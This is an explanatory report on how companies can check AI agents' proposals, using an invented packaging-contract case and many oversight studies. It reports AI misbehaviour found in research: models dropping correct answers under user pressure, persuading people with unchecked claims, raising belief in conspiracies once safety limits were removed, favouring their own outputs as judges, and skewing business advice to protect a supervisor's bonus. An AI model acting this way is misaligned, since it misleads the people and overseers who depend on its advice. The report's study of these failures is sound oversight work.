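*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from May and June 2023 in which 758 BCG consultants did business tasks. For 373 of them, the researchers chose a task that looked suitable for GPT-4 but was likely to mislead it. These consultants had to tell the chief executive of Kleding, a clothing company with one brand each for men, women and children, which brand to invest in to increase revenue. They had up to an hour, a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders.

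Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, according to a summary of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026). In the two groups with GPT-4, 60.0% and 70.6% did, an average drop of about 19 percentage points. Graders still found the recommendations more coherent when consultants had used AI, even when the answer was wrong.

The 72 consultants in Randazzo and colleagues' study appear to have worked on the same case. If so, Downes's doubt that the case had a correct answer looks weak, since more than four in five consultants found it without help.

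The link may also explain why the reports differ on the number of consultants. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244, not 72. Perhaps 244 people used GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to validate its output. The total of 4,339 prompts fits this better, because it works out to about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72, or one a minute for an hour. On this reading, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4, which could have done as much damage as anything the model wrote to the others.

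The fall in correct answers therefore can't be attributed to persuasion under questioning. Some consultants may have accepted GPT-4's first answer. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) traces the experiment to a working paper of September 2023, two and a half years before the journal published it. Both BCG studies are useful as history, but Okafor can't use either to predict how a current agent will respond to him.

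### When a model gives up a right answer

Language models agree too readily in some settings, although one of Randazzo's co-authors, quoted on the MIT Sloan faculty page *Katherine C. Kellogg*, urges people to stop thinking of them as "over-agreeable followers". Ferrazzi and Smith describe Anthropic research in which leading AI assistants favoured answers that matched the user's views over more truthful ones. The people who rated the answers sometimes preferred the agreeable ones, so training on such ratings can reinforce the tendency. Ferrazzi and Smith also cite a Stanford study in which 11 models endorsed users' behaviour in personal disputes substantially more often than other people did.

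Neither of those findings involves a fact in a contract. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) comes closer, presenting conversations in which GPT-4o-mini answered a factual question correctly, then switched to a false answer after researchers argued for it over several turns. Each time, the model repeated the false answer when they asked the original question again without the argument. Because these are selected conversations with a small model from 2024, they show that a model can give way, but not how often a newer one would.

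Suppose the packaging proposal correctly gives the notice period as 90 days, but Okafor remembers 30 days from an older contract and tells the agent so. If the agent apologises and changes the figure, it will seem to confirm his mistake, and he may become more sure of it.

So whether the agent defends or withdraws a claim doesn't show whether the claim is right. In another invented example, Okafor challenges 100 of the agent's claims, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The agent defends 64 of the right claims and 14 of the wrong ones. Of these 78 claims, 18% are wrong, only slightly less than the 20% among all 100. The agent withdraws the other 22 claims, of which 16 are right. If Okafor treated every withdrawal as a correction, he would remove 6 errors and introduce 16.

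These rates would differ from one agent to another. A company could estimate them for its own agent by taking claims that someone has already checked, some right and some wrong, and challenging each in the same words. Until then, Okafor should look for new evidence in the reply and ignore how firmly or politely the agent puts it. The agent at Project Vend backed down over the onion contract, but the employee was right only because the law existed.

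### How persuasive newer models are

The best evidence on recent models is about politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human. The AI shifted opinions further than every group of human persuaders did.

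| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

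The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. With them, it made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

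In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Other experiments also give little reason to think an argument is true because it is persuasive. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. With its safety restrictions removed, the model raised belief in the theory as effectively as it lowered it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models persuaded people in 83% of trials, while human persuaders succeeded in 65%. Human persuaders were clearly more successful when they argued for the truth.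 The estimated benefit for models was smaller and uncertain, but the experiment does not establish that it differed from the benefit for humans.

### How far this applies to a purchasing director

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI to persuade, using a strategy that had worked well in earlier research. The packaging agent may have no such instruction, but its job is to recommend a supplier, and it may write like an advocate. The GPT-4 study suggests that a model can argue persistently without anyone asking it to, but it tested one older model on one task.

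Political opinions are also easier to move with words alone, because often no document can settle the matter. Okafor can open the supplier's quotation, has much more than £1 at stake, and knows the business. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over people was somewhat smaller when the person being persuaded already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), so expertise may help a little. An average shift on an opinion scale can't be converted into a number of bad contracts.

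Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. This result looks more worrying for an approver with doubts. The effects faded, and the AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. But Okafor could have signed a two-year contract on the day of the conversation, so the fading would be little help.

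The finding about volume probably applies best here. An agent can answer one question about delivery with 30 new claims, and Okafor can't check them all. The company could limit each reply to about 50 words and one linked document. The experiment made messages shorter and slower at the same time, so we can't tell which change removed the AI's lead. But short replies would at least leave Okafor with less to check.

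### Questions with checkable answers

Okafor will learn more from a question whose answer he can check against a record outside the conversation than from "Are you sure this is the best supplier?", which invites the agent to repeat its case or back down. Three questions with checkable answers suit the packaging contract (the details are again invented).

Okafor could start by asking, "What would change your recommendation?" The contract obliges the company to buy a million boxes over two years for $400,000. The next-best supplier charges 45.5 cents a box ($455,000 for a million) and sets no minimum. A good answer would give a threshold. The second supplier is cheaper if the company needs fewer than about 880,000 boxes ($400,000 ÷ $0.455), which is only 12% below the forecast. Okafor can repeat the division himself and then check the production plan, which he already has reason to doubt. An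 answer such as "a significant change in market conditions" would give him nothing to test.

Then he could ask, "Which figure matters most, and where did it come from?" He should choose his own answer to the first part before he asks. The agent might name the price, but a written quotation fixes that. The forecast of 500,000 boxes a year is much less certain, and the agent's first answer shows how small a drop would reverse the ranking. If the agent cites the purchasing system as its source, Okafor should find out who entered the number. The agent entered it a week after the trial order, so the figure in the system is only the agent's own estimate. He needs the sales or production plan behind it.

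The third question is "What did you look for and not find?" The approval screen shows that the agent found no delivery data for last winter, but not how thoroughly it searched. A useful answer lists the places it searched and the people it contacted, and Okafor can compare the list with the action log. If the log shows a web search but no request to the supplier, he can ask the supplier for its December and January records. "I found no problems" is a much weaker answer, because it would be equally true if the agent had never looked.

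None of the experiments described here tested these questions, so they are only advice. The nearest evidence is mixed. In the maze experiments, explanations that made an answer quick to check reduced over-reliance. In the Microsoft studies, however, people accepted just as many wrong answers with a display of the agent's assumptions as without one. The questions will probably help only if Okafor follows up on the answers.

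The advice from the GPT-4 study's researchers is also untested. They suggest checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral, academic replies, and using a separate AI system as a critic. Ferrazzi and Smith recommend moving important checks to a different session and watching for replies that become longer or more confident after a challenge. Okafor can use those signs to decide when to stop arguing and open the documents, but they don't prove that the agent is wrong, since a correct answer to a difficult question may also need a longer reply.

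A convincing answer can also include terms that aren't in the contract. For example, the agent might tell Okafor that the supplier will waive the minimum purchase if the product is discontinued. Okafor should then look for that promise in the contract. If it isn't there, the agent has to get the supplier to add it, and Okafor has to approve the new version.

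## Adding a second reviewer

Okafor may still miss a defect after reading the file and questioning the agent. The company could ask a second person to review the contract, or have a separate AI system list the proposal's faults. It could also have two AI systems argue for and against signing, with Okafor as the judge. It shouldn't wait for him to ask for help, because in an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers' requests for further review matched their performance little better than chance.

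### The two-person rule in banks

Banks call their version of a second review "maker-checker" or the "four-eyes principle". One employee, the maker, enters a payment. The software holds it until a different employee, the checker, has compared it with the customer's instruction and released it. Requiring two people protects against fraud as well as mistakes, because a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.

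An agent can make a company appear to follow this rule when it doesn't. If a purchasing manager tells the agent what to buy and then approves the contract, one person has controlled both steps. In the packaging case, Ruiz sets the agent's instructions and Okafor approves the result, so two people are involved.

Extra checkers are little help if they share a misunderstanding. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but also sent them about $894 million of loan principal. According to the 2021 judgment *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, one person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third approved it. All three wrongly believed that changing one setting would keep the principal inside the bank, when the software required changing three settings.

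### How much a second person adds

Suppose Okafor and a colleague each catch 45% of defective contracts and miss the other 55%. If their misses are independent, both miss about 30% of them (0.55 × 0.55), so together they catch about 70%.

Independence means that the colleague is as likely to catch a defect Okafor missed as any other defect. That is unlikely if some defects are hard for everyone to catch. For example, if both reviewers caught 75% of the easier half of defects and 15% of the harder half, each would catch 45% overall, but together they would catch only 61%.

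The gain also shrinks if the colleague sees Okafor's approval and checks less carefully. The last column below shows the value of a review by a colleague who reviews only the contracts Okafor has approved, calculated with the earlier formula and the same invented inputs.

| Situation | Colleague's catch rate on defects Okafor missed | Caught by at least one of them | Extra value per contract submitted |
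|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviews | 45% | 70% | $439 |
| Same defects hard for both | 29% | 61% | $169 |
| Colleague relies on Okafor's approval | 20% | 56% | $27 |

The $27 is slightly too low, because a colleague who relaxed would probably also refuse fewer sound contracts. If either reviewer can refuse a contract and each refuses 10% of the sound ones, two reviewers working independently would together refuse 19% of them. The colleague should therefore record a decision before seeing Okafor's, and the two should discuss any disagreement before the company refuses a contract.

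### Do people check less when someone else checks too?

People often put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins asked people to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones, so they couldn't tell whether anyone else was shouting. People made 82% as much noise as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% as much when they believed five others were.

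Two experiments used tasks closer to reviewing. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* that two-person crews in a simulated flight were about as prone to automation bias as people working alone. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 people look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half believed that a robot had inspected the boards first, and could see what it had marked. They found an average of 3.3 of the defects the robot had missed, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched about the same amount of each board and took about the same time, so the participants who saw the robot's marks probably paid less attention, which a record of their time would not have shown.

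None of these people had to sign a contract or be named as responsible for it. Later experiments on shouting found that people loafed much less when they thought the researchers could measure their individual effort. The packaging company could similarly keep each reviewer's findings separate to see who caught what.

### AI critics

OpenAI built CriticGPT, the best-known early AI critic, to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. In earlier work described in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), people who saw AI critiques beside a summary found about 50% more flaws than they did unassisted.

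*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained and tested CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded the changes. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rank highly. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good.

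OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. When contractors started from its critiques and could add or delete comments, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and had fewer false faults, though still more than critiques that people wrote alone. People with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it in 60% of comparisons.

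The same research shows that a second person may add little. When a second contractor looked at answers that a first had rated flawless, the second found serious fault with only 6%. When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer rated flawless and a contractor read its critique, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious 24% of the time. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, but they suggest that an AI critic can direct people to answers that deserve another look.

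Newer critics can find many planted errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. In the packaging file, failing to mention the customer who left because of late deliveries would be an omission of this kind.

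Finding an error doesn't guarantee that a person will act on it well. In tests of *EduPanel* (2026), a system of three AI agents that judges teaching videos, experts checked its output and caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted in it, but also wrongly objected to 10% of its correct output. The experts revised 17% of their own ratings where the system was right and 21% where it was wrong, so its advice did little to help them change the right ratings.

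*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) is more encouraging. People who judged a small model's answers to maths exam questions were right 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the model itself. People who judged critiques of those answers were right 56% of the time. But maths questions have right answers, and the test did not involve professionals deciding whether to spend money.

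### The cost of false faults

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also made more false claims. A critic's catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many false faults it reported, which Litvak did not measure. If a critic lists 12 faults in the packaging contract and only three are real, Okafor has to investigate nine false ones and may start to ignore the list.

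Some false faults come from gaps in the critic's knowledge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested having one model review another model's work. Of 1,995 false faults, 187 (9.4%) seemed to reflect the reviewing model's training, and most of these claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. The researchers sorted the false faults by keyword and did not validate the sorting. A purchasing critic might similarly report that a supplier doesn't exist if the company was founded after the critic's training ended.

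Okafor can't rely on the "critical" label to choose which faults to read. The reviewing models gave one of their top two severity labels to 70% of the real faults, but also to 55% of the false ones. Some of the "false" faults may have been real defects that predated the researchers' test. He would do better to start with faults that could change the decision and that he can check in a document.

A shared critique can also make human reviewers less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small test in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The two groups were made up of different people, so the critique may not have caused the narrower range. But if Okafor and his colleague both start from the same critic's list, they may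 well overlook the same things, so one of them should review the contract without it.

### When two models make the same mistake

A company might expect a critic from a different AI provider to give an independent opinion. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

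| Results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using two of the best models therefore doesn't guarantee two independent opinions.

Having several models vote doesn't solve the problem of models making the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

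Combining lists of faults works better than voting, because a fault that only one critic finds stays on the list. Together, all the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured how much the errors caught by different AI reviewers overlapped on astrophysics papers. The correlation between pairs ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means that one reviewer's catches don't help predict the other's and 1 means that both catch the same errors.

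The earlier calculation for two human reviewers can take this into account. If each critic misses a share q of the errors and the correlation is r, the share that both miss is:

q² + r·q(1 − q)

Two critics that each catch 45% of faults (q = 0.55) would together catch about 70% if they were independent, about 65% at a correlation of 0.2, and about 56% at 0.54. The second critic would also add its own false faults.

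Separate evidence may matter more than a separate model. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) cites a test of 2,880 scenarios in which different models voted on the same evidence and approved 62.9% of risky proposals. With independent sources, the figure was 22.9%. Because these figures cover only risky proposals, the independent sources may also have led to more refusals of sound ones. For the packaging contract, a second model would need its own access to the purchasing records, or permission to contact former customers.

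A critic also needs something to compare the proposal with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers of software need both different models and an external statement of what the software should do. In the packaging case, the equivalent is Ruiz's original instruction.

### AI judges and AI-written text

AI judges can favour text that resembles their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to rate their own summaries above those by other models or people, even when human raters saw no difference in quality. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found a similar preference when models screened résumés.

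Shared mistakes can produce a similar result even when the judge has no preference for style. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined how GPT-5.4 judged 908 comments from reviews of scientific papers. The model rejected 41 comments that both human experts considered correct and accepted 13 that both considered incorrect. It was also more likely to dismiss a comment based on partial evidence if a person had written it. Similar problems could arise when a company uses AI to handle disagreements between people and its agent. If Okafor's colleague objects to the contract, the objection should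 go straight to Okafor, without an AI system first deciding whether it has merit.

### Who the AI reviewer reports to

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether an AI system's business advice depends on the manager it reports to. The study asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on investments such as a $75,000 research programme. Every model received instructions to be objective and consider long-term value, along with information that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million.

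In half the trials, the company was heading for $9.77 million, so cutting the research would secure the bonus. In the other half, it was heading for $9.84 million and the bonus was already safe. The researchers also varied two sentences so that the AI reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor.

When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 3.5 points for models that reported to the board and 4.3 for those that reported to the auditor. There was no such rise for an equipment purchase that would not affect operating income.

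The reporting line alone accounts for only part of this. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor was 3.8 points, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (one-sided p = 0.065). The gap between the chief executive and the board and auditor groups combined was clearer (4.2 points, p = 0.027). Five of the eight models responded significantly to the bonus when they reported to the chief executive, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. So and Imas chose some models because they expected a response, so five in eight isn't an estimate of how many AI systems in general would respond.

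A follow-up with four models gives stronger evidence that the supervisor's interest matters. All four models reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. Recommended cuts rose by 12.2 points when the chief executive got the bonus and by 4.2 points when the other executive did.

Suppose Okafor earns a bonus for cutting costs this year, and the AI critic reports to him. The critic might play down the risks of a cheap supplier, though nobody has tested this with contract reviews. The company could have the critic report to the finance department and keep bonus documents out of the files the critic sees. Changing the reporting line alone would not be enough, since models that reported to the auditor also responded to the bonus.

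Specific instructions can help. A general request to disclose conflicts of interest had an uncertain effect in the experiment, but when So and Imas named the bonus as a conflict that must not influence the recommendation, the response fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. The packaging company could run a test they suggest on its own critic by giving it the same contract several times, changing only whether its supervisor would benefit, and checking whether the advice changes.

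### Can an AI critic choose the best supplier?

*Do Humans and GAI See Eye to Eye?* (2026), by McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo in the Journal of Business Logistics, is unusually close to the packaging case. They compared AI evaluations of 123 real bids with the scores procurement professionals had given them. The bids were for 31 complex State of Ohio IT projects in 2023 and 2024. The models were OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1.

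According to Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers*, the models agreed fairly well with the professionals on whether bids met requirements, such as technical specifications and certificates, and their scores on these requirements were fairly stable. Their scores varied much more on what set suppliers apart, such as experience or approach to the project. A model could give the same bid a noticeably different score when evaluating it again with the same prompt.

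Agreement with professionals doesn't prove that a score is right, because the professionals may have misjudged some bids. It also doesn't show which supplier would have performed best. *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (2026) tested AI evaluations of business strategy and found that even simple judgements can be unstable.

The instability can still be useful. If the critic scores the recommended supplier several times and the results vary widely, Okafor should examine that part of the bid himself. Stable scores are weaker evidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

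John Belden, of the advisory firm UpperEdge, gives an example of a mistake that might well be stable. A client had asked for contract terms that would let it leave a project early. An AI review described these "off-ramps" as a significant advantage, but the conditions attached to them made them extremely difficult to use. Belden's firm sells contract advice, so he has an interest in showing that AI misses things, but anyone can check for such a problem by working through the clause. Okafor could ask the critic to list every step, date and cost of leaving the packaging contract after six months.

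### Two AI systems arguing before a human judge

A single critic gives Okafor only one side's case. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's claims, while a person judges. This could help because exposing a false claim may be easier than defending it, so the judge can learn from the exchange even if they couldn't solve the whole problem alone.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories the judges had not read. The debaters could see the text and quote from it, and software showed the judges which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

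*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a more realistic subject, claims about COVID-19. Its judges, recruited online, held either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease and had to decide whether the claims were true. Some read a debate, while others talked with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

| Arrangement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
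| Two AI systems in debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The single adviser did the most harm when it argued against judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. An approver who hears only the purchasing agent's case is in a similar position, although Okafor can also open the supplier's documents.

Replacing the human judge with another AI system could remove the benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges that started with high accuracy became less accurate after a debate, because they abandoned more right answers than wrong ones. When the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold mistaken beliefs, debate pushed those judges further towards their mistakes.

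The questions in both experiments with human judges had known right answers, but "Should we sign with this supplier?" may not have one. Two equally good debaters could also make a poor option look as reasonable as a good one. Like questioning the agent, a debate can't bring out facts that the systems don't have.

A debate may work better on a narrower question, such as "Will the company need at least 880,000 boxes in the next two years?" Below that number, the next-best supplier is cheaper. One system could argue that demand will hold up and the other that it will fall, each linking its claims to sales records or production plans. Okafor would still have to decide how much risk the company should take, but he would know more about the main uncertainty.

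### Matching the reviewer to the error

No experiment has compared all three arrangements on the same business proposals, so the matches below are based on separate studies and on what each reviewer can know.

| Error in the packaging proposal | Most suitable addition | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong fact:** the price leaves out delivery | An AI critic with access to the original documents | Confirm the faults that could change the decision, and look for missing evidence |
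| **Exceeded authority:** the trial order adds a third year | Software for limits it can count, and a critic with the original instructions and earlier contracts for the rest | Ruiz decides whether to allow an exception |
| **Poor judgement:** the company may soon drop the product | A second person with different knowledge, who decides before seeing Okafor's view | Compare reasons, with a debate on any uncertain forecast |

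A critic is the easiest reviewer to add for catching wrong facts, because it can check all 40 claims and Okafor can use a document to confirm each error it finds. When the problem is exceeded authority, a second purchasing manager might miss the trial order just as Okafor did, so access to the earlier contracts matters more than another signature.

The choice of colleague matters most when the problem is poor judgement. Someone else in purchasing would probably know the same suppliers and share Okafor's interest in a low price. A production planner may know less about contracts but is more likely to know whether the company will still need the boxes next year.

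## Measuring whether approvals catch errors

After a few years, the packaging company might have 1,000 approvals on file, each with a name, a date and a time. These records would show that someone clicked "approve" each time, but not whether anyone checked the proposals or how many defective ones got through.

Long before AI agents existed, auditors had to decide whether managers' reviews of company accounts caught mistakes. The US audit regulator issued an alert, PCAOB (2013), after its inspectors had often found deficiencies in how auditors did this. A manager's signature provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective (Center for Audit Quality, 2019). The auditor should also look at how the reviewer found and investigated important differences, and what they concluded.

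Okafor could leave such evidence in one line: "Expected $360,000, agent's price is $400,000, difference is delivery, confirmed in the quotation." An auditor can check that explanation, which a click alone would not provide.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks keep a profile of each AI agent, recording its permitted actions, its degree of autonomy, its controls and the evidence for all of these. Under this proposal, a bank may claim that people approve every important action only if its logs show real review. If people accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous, whatever its settings.

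### What time, edits, refusals and confidence can show

Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long approvers take and how often they edit or refuse proposals. A company could also ask approvers how confident they are. Each measure can reveal a problem, but none can show that approvals catch errors.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the file | Whether a slow approver was checking, confused or on the phone |
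| Edit rate | Approvers who never change anything | Whether an edit removed a serious defect or a comma |
| Refusal rate | Approvers who never refuse anything | Whether they refused the right proposals |
| Stated confidence | Cases where the approver admits to doubts | Whether a confident approver is right |

The refusal rate is especially easy to misread. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are defective, and two approvers each review all 1,000 and refuse 50, a rate of 5%. One refuses exactly the defective proposals, while the other refuses 50 at random and stops only two or three defective ones. A falling rate could mean that the agent has improved or that the approver has stopped reading the proposals.

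Setting targets for these measures would make them less reliable, because approvers could meet the targets without reviewing proposals carefully. An approver who has to spend five minutes on each proposal can leave it open on the screen, and one who has to edit 10% of proposals can change a few adjectives. The measures are more useful for choosing which approvals to examine, such as a $400,000 contract approved in 40 seconds.

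Hsu and colleagues do not say how many seconds or refusals would be enough, and they acknowledge that any thresholds need testing in real workplaces. They also want evidence from a sample of reviews checked for quality.

### Silent defects in a coding experiment

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these measures with whether people caught an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python programming supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automated checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks.

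Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their work had to pass the automated checks before they handed it in, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

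Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a recorded result (39%). They had also done some checking in most of the other cases.

| How the case ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
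| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. If Okafor usually gives himself a 4 and today gives himself a 2, the company has a reason to recheck the proposal. But his usual 4 doesn't show that he is more careful than a colleague who usually gives herself a 3.

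Time differed much more, averaging 10.8 minutes on the cases participants resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so it may be partly a result of finding the defect. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, average time did not predict accuracy.

Participants spent about 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during the pauses, which software that counts keystrokes would record as inactivity. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably indicate whether participants fixed the defect.

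Programming skill predicted how many silent defects people fixed. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so daily use of agents may be a poor reason for a purchasing department to choose someone as an approver.

A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive.

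The fix rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. People checked just as often in both rounds but recognised more of the defects in the second. They had seen their results between rounds, and one participant said that a failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice could also explain the improvement, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

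### From code to contracts

In a business proposal, the equivalents of the automated checks are working links, correct totals and a green tick beside each requirement. Okafor can confirm all of them and still miss a price that leaves out delivery. He needs to ask what could make this contract wrong, then look for evidence that would reveal it. For example, he could ask whether the ranking would change with delivery included, which is a more specific check than asking the agent to double-check its work.

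Finding the evidence may be harder with a contract. A programmer can enter a refund and see a wrong total in seconds, but Okafor can't run a contract to see whether its exit clause works. However, he can refuse a contract without knowing how to fix it, whereas participants in the experiment had to fix the code.

The 39% average does not generalize, because it depends on which defects were chosen. Success ranged from 8% on one coding task to 75% on another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if a task were serious.

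Medical notes are a closer match because clinicians review and sign text drafted by an AI system. *For the record*, a review of research on these notes, reports that human checking makes a meaningful difference, but that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that recorded a splint and a dressing the patient had never received. Five of six physicians removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in. One case can't establish a pattern, but it is consistent with the coding result that knowledge of the work matters.

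### When confidence rises without quality

An approver who works on a proposal with an agent, by asking questions or changing terms, becomes partly its author. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports an experiment on how AI help affects authors' confidence. In December 2024, 976 managers recruited online each wrote a plan for a profitable technology company that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They estimated the plan's chance of success and rated their confidence in their reasoning from 1 to 7, then revised the plan and gave both ratings again.

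Some managers revised their plans alone, and some used GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot. Others used an agentic system built on the same model, which sent each request to one of two assistants, one that proposed business theories and one that gave guidance on them. Two experts rated every plan before and after revision without knowing what help each manager had received.

The table shows how much more each measure rose with AI than without it. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

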